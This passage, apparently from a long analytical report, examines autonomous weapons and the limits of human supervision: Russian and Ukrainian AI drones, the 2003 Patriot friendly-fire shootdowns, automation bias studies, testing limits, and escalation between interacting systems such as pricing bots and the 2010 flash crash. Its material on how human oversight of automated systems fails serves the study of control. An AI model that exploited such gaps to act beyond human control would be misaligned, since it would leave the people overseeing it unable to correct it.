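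The most closely examined case involves a different drone, the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft. On 6 July 2026 about six Molniyas flew together towards a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one exploded nearby, killing three civilians. Investigators told the *New York Times* that operators had directed the drone to the gas station and that its software chose the final target during the approach. They believe developers had trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and never reached the tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

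The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none was sending radio signals, so very likely nobody was controlling them at the end. But a drone without an antenna could have been flying to fixed coordinates. Reporters saw two recovered drones, each with a small Nvidia computer inside, and Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. The evidence that the drones chose their targets is computer code that lists the kinds of object to attack, and only specialists on the Ukrainian side appear to have examined it. The published photographs do not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people.

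What the software chose is also debatable. If the operator's target was the gas station, the drone only picked the spot to hit, which the Pentagon's definition might treat as guidance. If the operator sent the drone to attack any propane tank it could find in the area, the drone was an autonomous weapon.

Ukraine is moving in the same direction more cautiously, or at least more quietly. Meduza reports, citing former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Yet UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* explains that the defence ministry's rules forbid fully autonomous operation. It traces the claim that autonomous drones have already killed soldiers to the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He said that ten quadcopters with no link to an operator attacked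 Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years earlier, and that a later inspection flight found that a couple of soldiers and a truck had been hit. His account may well be true, but in August 2026 it was still the only evidence.

Well-informed people disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist at all. In April 2026 Euromaidan Press concluded from more than a dozen interviews that they did not exist, though one of the developers it interviewed said that both sides already had the capability but seldom used it. The sceptics mostly meant that no autonomous weapon worked reliably and in large numbers, and they were right about that.

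### Swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that adjust to one another in flight. The V2U is the best documented case in this war. CSIS reports that V2Us coordinate using visual markings, which let each drone track the others by camera, without radio. People decide where to send the group and appear to have no role after that. There is reasonable evidence that the drones fly as a group, but little evidence of more complex coordination, such as dividing targets among themselves. Russia's Molniyas also arrive in groups, but they may simply be following the same route rather than adjusting to one another.

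Israel's army used a group of small drones to look for militants in Gaza in May 2021, which *New Scientist* described as the first use of a swarm in combat. Soldiers directed the strikes that followed. In 2020 a Chinese state-owned company released a promotional video of small attack drones leaving launch tubes on a truck in quick succession. The video shows that China was working on swarms, but it is poor evidence of how the drones would behave in battle.

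### Interception

Air defence has the strongest case for automation, because the targets are fast and usually carry nobody. РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони почали самостійно збивати "Шахеди" (відео перехоплення)* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Fedorov, then defence minister, announced that Ukraine was expanding production of an interceptor drone that automates 95 per cent of the work of bringing down a Shahed. The operator watches the targets move in real time, picks one and orders the strike, and the interceptor flies to the target, recognises it and homes in. The system has passed a combat trial in the Kharkiv region, but the 95 per cent is the minister's figure and it is unclear what it measures, though the remaining 5 per cent includes the decision to attack.

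Interceptor drones of all kinds account for nearly 30 per cent of Ukraine's aerial kills, according to UNITED24 Media. Ukraine also has more than a dozen AI-guided gun turrets near Kyiv that fire clouds of shrapnel at jet drones on their final approach (NV, *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds*, 2026). If the crew lets a turret fire by itself, the turret works much like a ship's Phalanx gun.

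Missile defences are more autonomous. In January 2024 the American destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a cruise missile fired by Houthi forces in Yemen, when it was about a mile away and seconds from the ship. There seems to be no public record of whether the crew had set the gun to fire by itself. Israel's Trophy, which protects tanks, fires at incoming rockets without the crew's approval because they could not respond in time. Both systems have a good record, but the Patriot's accidents show how such automation can still go wrong.

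### Decision support for commanders

Decision-support software gathers reports from many sensors and ranks possible targets or suggests a response, but it does not fire weapons and leaves the decision to an officer. Ukraine's battle-management system, Delta, brings such reports together and supplies data that can be used to train AI. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that Russia is trying to build an equivalent but is behind.

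The American effort is larger and less finished. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and commanders across all its services. AI is supposed to sort and analyse the incoming information "with increasing speed and autonomy", and the plan extends to the communications that control nuclear weapons. In 2025 government auditors recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its spending on the project and measure progress, which suggests that the Pentagon did not clearly know how far the project had got. Contractors already sell programs that automatically assign tasks to drones and propose each step of an attack.

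Israel has used software to help identify targets in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported, citing interviews with intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people there as suspected militants. The army replied that its systems are only tools for analysts, who must examine each target themselves. The magazine and the army agree that people approved the strikes but disagree about how carefully they considered them.

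### Automated cyber operations

Machine speed is already normal in computer networks, where software can attack and defend without anything physical having to move. Security programs routinely block suspicious traffic and disconnect infected computers before any person has looked. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which seven computer systems spent hours finding flaws in one another's software and repairing their own without human help. Real attacks have since become more automated. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. People stepped in at only a few decision points, such as approving the move from scouting a network to breaking in. AI models have improved a great deal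 since then, so attackers may now need even fewer people. It is much less certain that any state retaliates automatically. Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, said in 2014 that the US National Security Agency was developing a program that could strike back without human approval, but the agency has never confirmed it. Automated defences face automated attacks all the time, but they normally block the attacker without striking back at another state.

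### Programmes and production

The United States has announced much more than it has fielded. In August 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. According to press accounts, it had delivered hundreds by the deadline. The $54.6 billion request for autonomous warfare would buy far more machines, though people will steer many of them. In 2025 the US Air Force began flying prototypes of uncrewed fighters that would accompany piloted aircraft. The Air Force says people will decide when these uncrewed fighters use weapons.

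China publishes its total defence budget, about 1.78 trillion yuan in 2025, but no figure for autonomy. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 Georgetown University study, used procurement contracts to estimate that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, but that estimate is now old. China displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground robots at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but the display did not show whether people or software would pick their targets. Israel, where the Harpy was developed, does not appear to publish a separate figure for autonomy.

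Russia's targets are easier to check. According to CSIS, a draft plan that mostly describes civilian aviation calls for about 130,000 larger drones a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035. Russia's progress in autonomy relies heavily on foreign parts. American companies supplied more than half of the 705 AI-related components that CSIS identified in Russian drones and similar systems. The Nvidia computer in the Molniya drone costs a few hundred dollars and is designed for civilian robots. Ukrainian intelligence found the same model in a new Russian cruise missile, made in March 2025, after Western export bans had begun. The missile may use it only for navigation, so the find does not prove that the missile chooses targets.

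Many other armies can afford these parts. Kempkey and colleagues add that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge from current wars, so techniques that Russia tests in Ukraine may spread elsewhere.

### When machines meet machines

Drones now fight other drones every day, and The Strategist calls robot-against-robot battles common. The closest case to autonomous weapons fighting each other came in late June 2026, when Ukrainian interceptor drones brought down AI-equipped Molniyas near Zaporizhzhia. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) names the two interceptor models but does not explain how their crews controlled them. Other Ukrainian interceptors still need an operator to order the strike, so a person probably approved these attacks too.

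Even if nobody did, this was hardly an exchange. The interceptors reacted to the Molniyas, but nothing suggests that the Molniyas detected the interceptors, changed course or fired back. The same is true when a ship's gun shoots down a missile. The argument about flash wars assumes that each side's weapons respond to the other's over several rounds. Outside computer networks, no public account describes such an exchange without human approval. A brief one could have gone unrecorded, since armies keep their software secret and the drones are usually destroyed.

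Armed forces have therefore moved part of the way towards the conditions the argument assumes. Russia has launched weapons that nobody could recall, and some of them probably chose their own targets, but Ukrainian forces say that Molniya drones typically come in groups of up to ten. The weapons that react within seconds mostly defend ships, tanks or cities against uncrewed threats. All the recent evidence of autonomous attack drones comes from a war that began years before anyone used them, so it cannot show how such weapons would behave in a crisis between two states still at peace.

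Armed forces may be closer to full autonomy than these small numbers suggest, because a software change could let drones that already lock on to targets choose them as well. Unreliable recognition is one obstacle, and armies may not want to give up the choice anyway. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, considers full autonomy technically possible but hardly desirable militarily. Walrus, the Ukrainian developer, said in the spring that he expected use to increase within 18 months, and President Zelensky has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

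## When a human supervisor can no longer intervene in time

If an autonomous weapon starts attacking the wrong targets, the harm it does depends largely on how soon someone stops it. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it. This concept helps test the claim that speed prevents human intervention, because it breaks the claim into measurable quantities.

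### Damage potential

Damage potential depends partly on the hazard of the task, meaning how much harm a mistake would cause where the machine is working. A faulty self-driving car can do far more harm than a faulty toaster, and is more likely to kill someone in a crowded street than on a closed track. For a weapon, the hazard grows with the size of the warhead, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets radars.

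The other factor is the time between failure and correction. Scharre compares the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. A HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, and a pilot has to launch it at a known or likely radar. A Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same fault and mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, the HARM could hit only what lay in front of it during its short flight, and a pilot who saw it go astray could hold back the rest. The Harpy would have far longer to find a wrong target, and its owner might be unable to recall any others already in the air. Each Harpy can destroy only one target, but a reusable drone with several missiles and the same fault could keep attacking until it had fired them all.

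The time to correction has five parts. Here is an invented example for a launcher with a human on the loop:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Noticing that something is wrong | 12 |
| Understanding what it is | 15 |
| Deciding to stop the launcher | 6 |
| Sending the order | 3 |
| The order taking effect | 4 |
| **Total** | **40** |

If the launcher fires every 5 seconds, it makes 8 wrong attacks before it stops. If 20 launchers share the same software and the same fault, they make 160, even if a single order stops them all. Scharre emphasizes this multiplication. Identical machines may all make the same mistake at the same time, which is very unlikely among thousands of soldiers.

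A faster weapon can make more wrong attacks in the same 40 seconds before the supervisor intervenes. If each of the 20 launchers fires once a second, they make 800 wrong attacks in that time, and a supervisor who reacts twice as quickly still allows 400. But if each launcher carries only 4 missiles, the total cannot exceed 80, however slow the supervisor is.

Better equipment can shorten some steps more than others. A stop button lets a supervisor send the order faster but doesn't help them understand the situation, which can be the slowest part. In 2009 the pilots of Air France Flight 447 recognised within eleven seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings, while the aircraft was flying normally. They then misread its behaviour until it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

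### How many targets one person can check

With a human in the loop, the machine waits for approval, so it makes no wrong attacks while the person thinks, but a real threat can get through in the meantime. An attack drone seen at 1,000 metres and flying at 50 metres a second will arrive in 20 seconds. If a person needs 5 seconds to check each drone before approving a shot, one person can check 4 in that time, and a raid of 100 needs 25 people.

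This is optimistic, because it leaves no time for the shot. If the defending weapon needs 5 seconds to reach its target, each person can check only 3 drones and the raid needs 34 people. The jet-powered drones that Russia now sends at Ukraine may cover a kilometre in six seconds, so each person would have time for one check and the crew would need 100 people. Spotting the slower drones at 2,000 metres would reduce the crew from 25 to 13, if we again leave no time for the shot. A better radar can therefore preserve human approval as well as improve the defence.

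Armies seem to be moving towards fewer people per target. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a program that analyses images and other data to find targets. With it, twenty people achieved results comparable to those of a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Each person in the smaller group must therefore answer for far more of the work.

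A crew can also approve firing on a whole raid at once, with an order to shoot at everything approaching from the east. This takes one person a few seconds, whether there are ten drones or a hundred, but nobody checks whether one of the targets is a friendly aircraft.

### Two friendly aircraft, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot's role in that war was to stop short-range ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. However, a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

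The first shootdown happened late on 22 March Greenwich time, early on the 23rd in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the sequence. Two British Tornado jets were returning to base, and the second had just begun its descent. The Patriot computer compared the second jet's flight path with a programmed description of an anti-radiation missile. The jet matched the description, which was very broad because it covered the many types of missile available worldwide and not just the threat from Iraq.

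The battery then sent the aircraft a coded identification request and got no reply. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, which the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's system. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider air traffic. They saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen.

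Scharre notes that the battery was in semi-autonomous mode, so a human approved this shot. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to engage early and trust the system, and waiting might have killed them if the symbol had been right.

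Commanders then tried to give themselves a chance to check before any launch. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this failed. Commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher can fire without a further order. The first available one fired, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

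According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Central Command found instead that the battery had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and that headquarters had then labelled the jet's flight path as a missile track. If Hawley is right that the track was false, it is unclear why the missile hit the F/A-18. Scharre suggests that the jet may simply have been nearby when the missile's seeker switched on. Hawley's explanation that the officer ordered a launch without realising it doesn't depend on where the track came from.

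An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and attributed it to hindsight.

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18 per cent) against friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties within reach of about 60 batteries, so Patriot shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,500. Friendly aircraft made up a large share of the engagements despite this low rate because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1.

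With a ratio like that, even a very good classifier produces many false alarms. Suppose it recognises all nine real missiles but mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. It then raises 41 false alarms and 9 true ones, so an operator who trusts every alarm is wrong about four times out of five. Either the actual software did much better than this, or its operators caught most of its mistakes.

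The shootdowns support the claim that human supervisors can lose the ability to intervene, but not quite in its usual form, which blames machine speed. A minute is a long time by that standard, and the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado mainly lacked independent information. According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons, so an operator who checks the computer's judgement on the screen mostly sees that judgement again. More time would probably have saved the Tornado, but only because the computer would have revised its classification. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false warning of American missiles in 1983, had a reason for doubt that did not come from his screen.

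People also make such mistakes with little or no advice from a machine. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy battery.

### Why a veto can fail

The general who commanded the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how Patriot had got into this position. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that one cause was automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users). The operators had little reason to check more carefully, because their training consisted largely of routine drills and left out test results showing that Patriot sometimes confused one kind of object with another. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had also strengthened everyone's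 trust in it.

Loss of attention is a separate problem, since even a sceptical operator has to be alert when a decision is needed. The general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people do this kind of work badly. Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped two steps instead of one. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Operators' skills also fade over years. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which found that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their ability to keep track of aircraft.

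The second shootdown also shows the danger of unclear operating modes. Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to fight the opening minutes of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Hawley considers the design reasonable for Safeguard but not for Patriot, which works in crowded skies. Once the automatic mode is on, operators have few chances to influence what happens. An officer who forgets which mode the batteries are in can therefore cause an attack by taking a step meant as a precaution.

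Too many alerts can also make a supervisor ineffective, because people learn to ignore alarms when most of them are false. Making the machine more accurate solves this problem but worsens automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make significantly more such errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. They also describe the opposite mistake, made in 1988 when the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* rejected correct information from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

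Ding (2024) disputes the emphasis on operators and military culture. He argues that the malfunction behind the Patriot shootdowns came from a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software, and that a better Army culture would not have prevented it. Hawley also traces the trouble to designers, so the two disagree more about the remedy than about the causes. If Ding is right, retraining crews will achieve little unless soldiers have more say while the software is being written. The British findings support both, because the overly broad description of a missile was a software choice, but a crew with different training might have waited.

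### What experiments have measured

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested automation bias on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify pictured aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten real ones, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft and some of its features hidden. In most of these rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

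People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them careful. That is plausible, but changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. Many participants also had good reason to want advice, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice round, when guessing would have given 2.5.

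Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjustment for other differences between the groups. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

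The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent. The cadets still relied less on advice after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for these scores. The researchers think military education probably helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The two groups differed in other ways, and the civilians took the test three years earlier.

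The figure for rejected correct advice is probably misleading as evidence that distrust is the bigger problem. Both groups appeared to reject correct advice in about 45 per cent of all trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice, but the count seems to include cadets whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had nothing to change. The analysis covered 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 is about 519). The figures for wrong advice have a similar flaw. They include participants who had already chosen the wrong answer and could not switch to it, so they understate how often bad advice overturns a correct answer.

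A real battery crew would probably do worse than the cadets. Participants in both experiments gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas the Patriot crew saw the computer's answer first. The advice in the experiments was also often wrong, while a real system is right nearly all the time, and according to Lyell and Coiera, people are less likely to catch the errors of such a system. None of the participants had been watching a screen all night, as a real crew may have. But experienced operators might do better than students, and there seems to be no public experiment on a working crew.

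Reaction times are easier to find for cars than for weapons. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported in 2017 that 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control from an automated car when it asked them to. With the launcher that fires every 5 seconds, delays of that length would allow between one and six wrong shots. The drivers faced no emergency, but they also didn't have to notice a fault themselves.

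Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects automation bias to be worst early in a technology's life, when people overestimate how well it works. Later they may trust it too little, until their expectations eventually match its performance. This can take a long time, judging by the Patriot missile system. By 2003 it had been in service for 19 years, and its success had made its users trust it more.

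### Control in advance

In at least some kinds of fighting, weapons must fire too quickly for a person to approve each shot, but people can still oversee them by setting limits beforehand. Hawley writes that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take part directly. People still decide where to put the battery, when to switch on the automatic mode and what it may fire at. They can also limit the area, the time and the number of shots, and these limits hold even when nobody has time to react.

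Scharre divides control over an unsupervised machine into the ability to predict what it will do and the ability to correct it when it goes wrong. Prediction includes knowing when the machine will fail in a given environment, so that people use it only where it works. If events move too fast for people to correct it, their control depends entirely on prediction.

During the war in Iraq, people predicted Patriot's behavior correctly in some situations but not in others. Operating largely automatically, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and destroyed at least eight. People had not approved every step, but the system did what they expected. They lost control when something unexpected happened, such as a friendly jet descending with broken identification equipment. The standby rule was also an attempt to control the system in advance, and it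 failed because the officer could not predict the effect of the word "ready".

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, but acknowledged that Patriot's automatic design would be necessary in a heavy missile attack. In 2003 crews faced nine missiles over a month, in a sky full of friendly aircraft, so the design suited the conditions poorly. Choosing the right mode for the conditions is one of the most important decisions people can make beforehand, and it requires them to know what those conditions are.

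Predicting how a weapon will behave requires testing, and showing that its failures are rare requires a very large number of tests. A rule of thumb in statistics is that after n trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. To show in advance, with that confidence, that a Patriot force would shoot down fewer than one friendly flight in 20,500, testers would need about 61,500 flights without a mistake, 1.5 times as many as coalition aircraft flew in the whole war. Computer simulation can supply large numbers of trials, but only of situations that someone thought to simulate.

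Scharre also urges caution because even rigorous testing can only reduce software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so at that rate it would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but nobody can be sure which ones. When F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, eight of them suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the international date line. Although everyone knew about the line, testing had not revealed how it would affect the software.

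Software that learns from examples is even harder to predict. Scharre describes an experiment in which image-recognition networks identified, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, animals or other objects in pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines. The networks were generally about as accurate as people, so they would have scored well on an ordinary test. But their mistakes were unlike human mistakes, which made them hard for an operator to anticipate. An enemy will also search for inputs that cause such mistakes.

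A prediction is also useful only if it reaches the people who need it. The Army had evidence that Patriot misclassified objects, but its crews didn't know. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. The advocacy group wants developers to disclose the relevant design choices for review before the government awards a contract. Patriot partly supports the group's argument, since no operator could have narrowed the computer's criteria for classifying an object as a missile in the minute available. But the Army could have improved crew training at any time, and Scharre reports that it has since corrected the problems behind the two shootdowns.

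Finally, predictions become less reliable over time. A ship's crew that switches on a gun for the next two minutes can be fairly sure what will be in front of it, while a crew that launches a Harpy at noon has to predict which radars will be on at half past two, and whose they will be.

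## What happens when opposing autonomous systems react to each other

An autonomous weapon's behaviour is hardest to predict when it meets another autonomous weapon, because each one reacts to what the other has just done. The radar that a Harpy attacks stays where it is whatever the Harpy does. Enemy drones, however, may respond by turning, scattering or shooting back, so an attacking drone's last move partly determines what its sensors pick up next.

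Reactions between systems can go wrong even among friendly forces. In 2003, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to his F-16, according to Scharre. Patriot radars are meant to track aircraft, but a pilot has good reason to treat a radar lock as the start of an attack. Both machines belonged to the United States, which could have tested them together as often as it liked.

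### Why testing each system alone is not enough

Suppose a state builds a drone that dodges whenever something comes within 50 metres and fires if the same object follows it through three dodges. In trials among birds and friendly drones, it never fires by mistake, because none of them follows it. A rival builds a drone that flies up to any unknown aircraft and stays 40 metres away until its camera has identified it. This drone also does well in trials. When the two meet near a border, the second drone approaches the first and follows it through three dodges, and the first fires at it, even though neither has malfunctioned.

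The two states could have found this out only by testing the drones together, but each keeps its software secret. Either could build a stand-in for the other's drone from wreckage, intelligence and guesswork. But the rival can change its software overnight, and if each side has five versions in service, there are 25 pairings to test. Trials against many plausible stand-ins would catch some problems, perhaps including this one, but could not show that the real pair is safe. Altmann and Sauer's conclusion that armed forces could not test or train for such encounters in advance is therefore slightly too strong.

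A state that published the rules its weapons follow could expose them to what Scharre calls behavioural hacking, in which an opponent exploits a machine whose behaviour it can predict. A rival that knew about the three dodges could lure the drone into wasting its ammunition, or into firing the first shot of a crisis on camera. Armies therefore have a reason to hide how their weapons behave from the rivals whose weapons will react to them.

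### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a system with complex interactions and tight coupling will sooner or later have a serious accident, even if every part of it seems safe enough. A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if trouble in one part quickly reaches the next, with little slack for anyone to step in. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, though they may be rare.

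Scharre's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag for other equipment covered the light that would have revealed it. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and stuck open, and its indicator failed. By his account, all this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with some 2,000 alarms, needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one.

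Scharre applies the theory to weapons and adds that war makes the problem worse. Everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, while an enemy looks for ways to make a weapon fail. When two armies' weapons start reacting to each other, they also form a single tightly coupled system that nobody designed or operates as a whole.

Perrow's theory gives no accident rate, which is a weakness, because even an accident that happens once in ten thousand years is inevitable given enough time. From the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks, and crews in which a junior sailor can stop a landing. These findings are a good reply to Perrow's pessimism about a single organisation, but they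 offer little comfort about two opposing forces, which do not rehearse together as a carrier's crew does every day with the same ship and aircraft.

### A minimal feedback model

A simple model shows when an exchange between two systems dies out. Side A answers B's last move with strength a, and side B answers A's last move with strength b. If a is 1.5, A fires an average of 1.5 shots for every shot from B. (These letters have nothing to do with the costs in Richardson's equations, although the condition for a runaway has the same form.)

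Suppose system A fires one shot at system B by mistake. If a and b are the numbers of shots A and B fire for each shot they receive, B replies with b shots and A answers with ab. After n rounds, A fires (ab)ⁿ shots at once. The exchange dies out if ab is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

Suppose A fires an average of a = 1.5 shots for each shot from B, and B fires an average of b = 0.5 for each shot from A, so ab is 0.75. A overreacts, but B is restrained enough that the exchange dies out. If A fires one shot by mistake, its shots add up to 1/(1 − 0.75), or 4, and B's to half of that, for a total of six. If B then installs new software that raises b to 0.8, ab becomes 1.2 and the exchange grows by 20 per cent a round, even though A's weapons and test results haven't changed.

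An exchange of fire that dies out can still do harm. When ab is 0.9, A ends up firing 10 shots because of its one mistake, and when ab is 0.99 it fires 100.

Whether an exchange is stable depends on the product of a and b, and each side knows only its own number. A can guard against escalation by choosing a small enough value for a, but this limits how much it can fire back. If A thinks b could be as high as 4, it has to keep a below 0.25, which means firing less than one shot for every four it receives. Few commanders would accept that rule for drones under attack.

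Many real weapons do nothing until a signal crosses a threshold, then respond strongly. The strength of their response can also change during a fight. It may fall as ammunition runs low, or rise if the software treats the first hit as proof that a war has begun.

### The $23.7 million textbook

Two booksellers once reproduced this model by accident. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) reports that a colleague looking for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, found two new copies on Amazon for well over a million dollars each. Eisen checked the prices every day and found that one seller, profnath, set its price once a day at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook, which some hours later set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) gives the same multipliers, rounded to 99.83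 and 127 per cent.

Each rule makes sense by itself. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to price it slightly below every other seller. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and would then have bought profnath's copy to send on, so it had to charge more than profnath. Tested against a competitor with a fixed price, each program would have set one sensible price and stopped.

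Together, they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in every round. Eisen recorded a price of $3,536,675.57 early on, and eight more rounds at this rate give a number within $100 of the 18 April peak. The next day profnath's price was $106.23, evidently because someone had noticed.

At this rate, a book that starts at $100 reaches $23.7 million in about 52 rounds. With one round a day, that takes 52 days, and either seller could have stopped it on any of those days. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* noted that the daily schedule kept the loop from getting completely out of hand. With one round a second, the same rise takes 52 seconds. A supervisor who needed 40 seconds to step in, like the one in the earlier launcher example, would find the price at about $1.35 million.

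Nobody bought the book, so the episode cost nothing. It is good evidence that two simple programs, each reasonable on its own, can escalate when they react to each other, and that their owners may not notice for weeks. It is weak evidence about how often this happens, since people remember the absurd prices and forget the millions of ordinary ones. A price ceiling in either program would also have stopped the escalation, and weapons have some built-in limits.

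### The crash of 6 May 2010

The other standard example, which involved more money and many more programs, is the collapse and recovery of American share prices in little more than half an hour on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which came out that September. For *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) had access to records of every trade in the market where the collapse started, which identified the accounts on both sides.

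That market traded the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or to insure against a fall. Prices were already unsteady that day, and buyers were growing scarce. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

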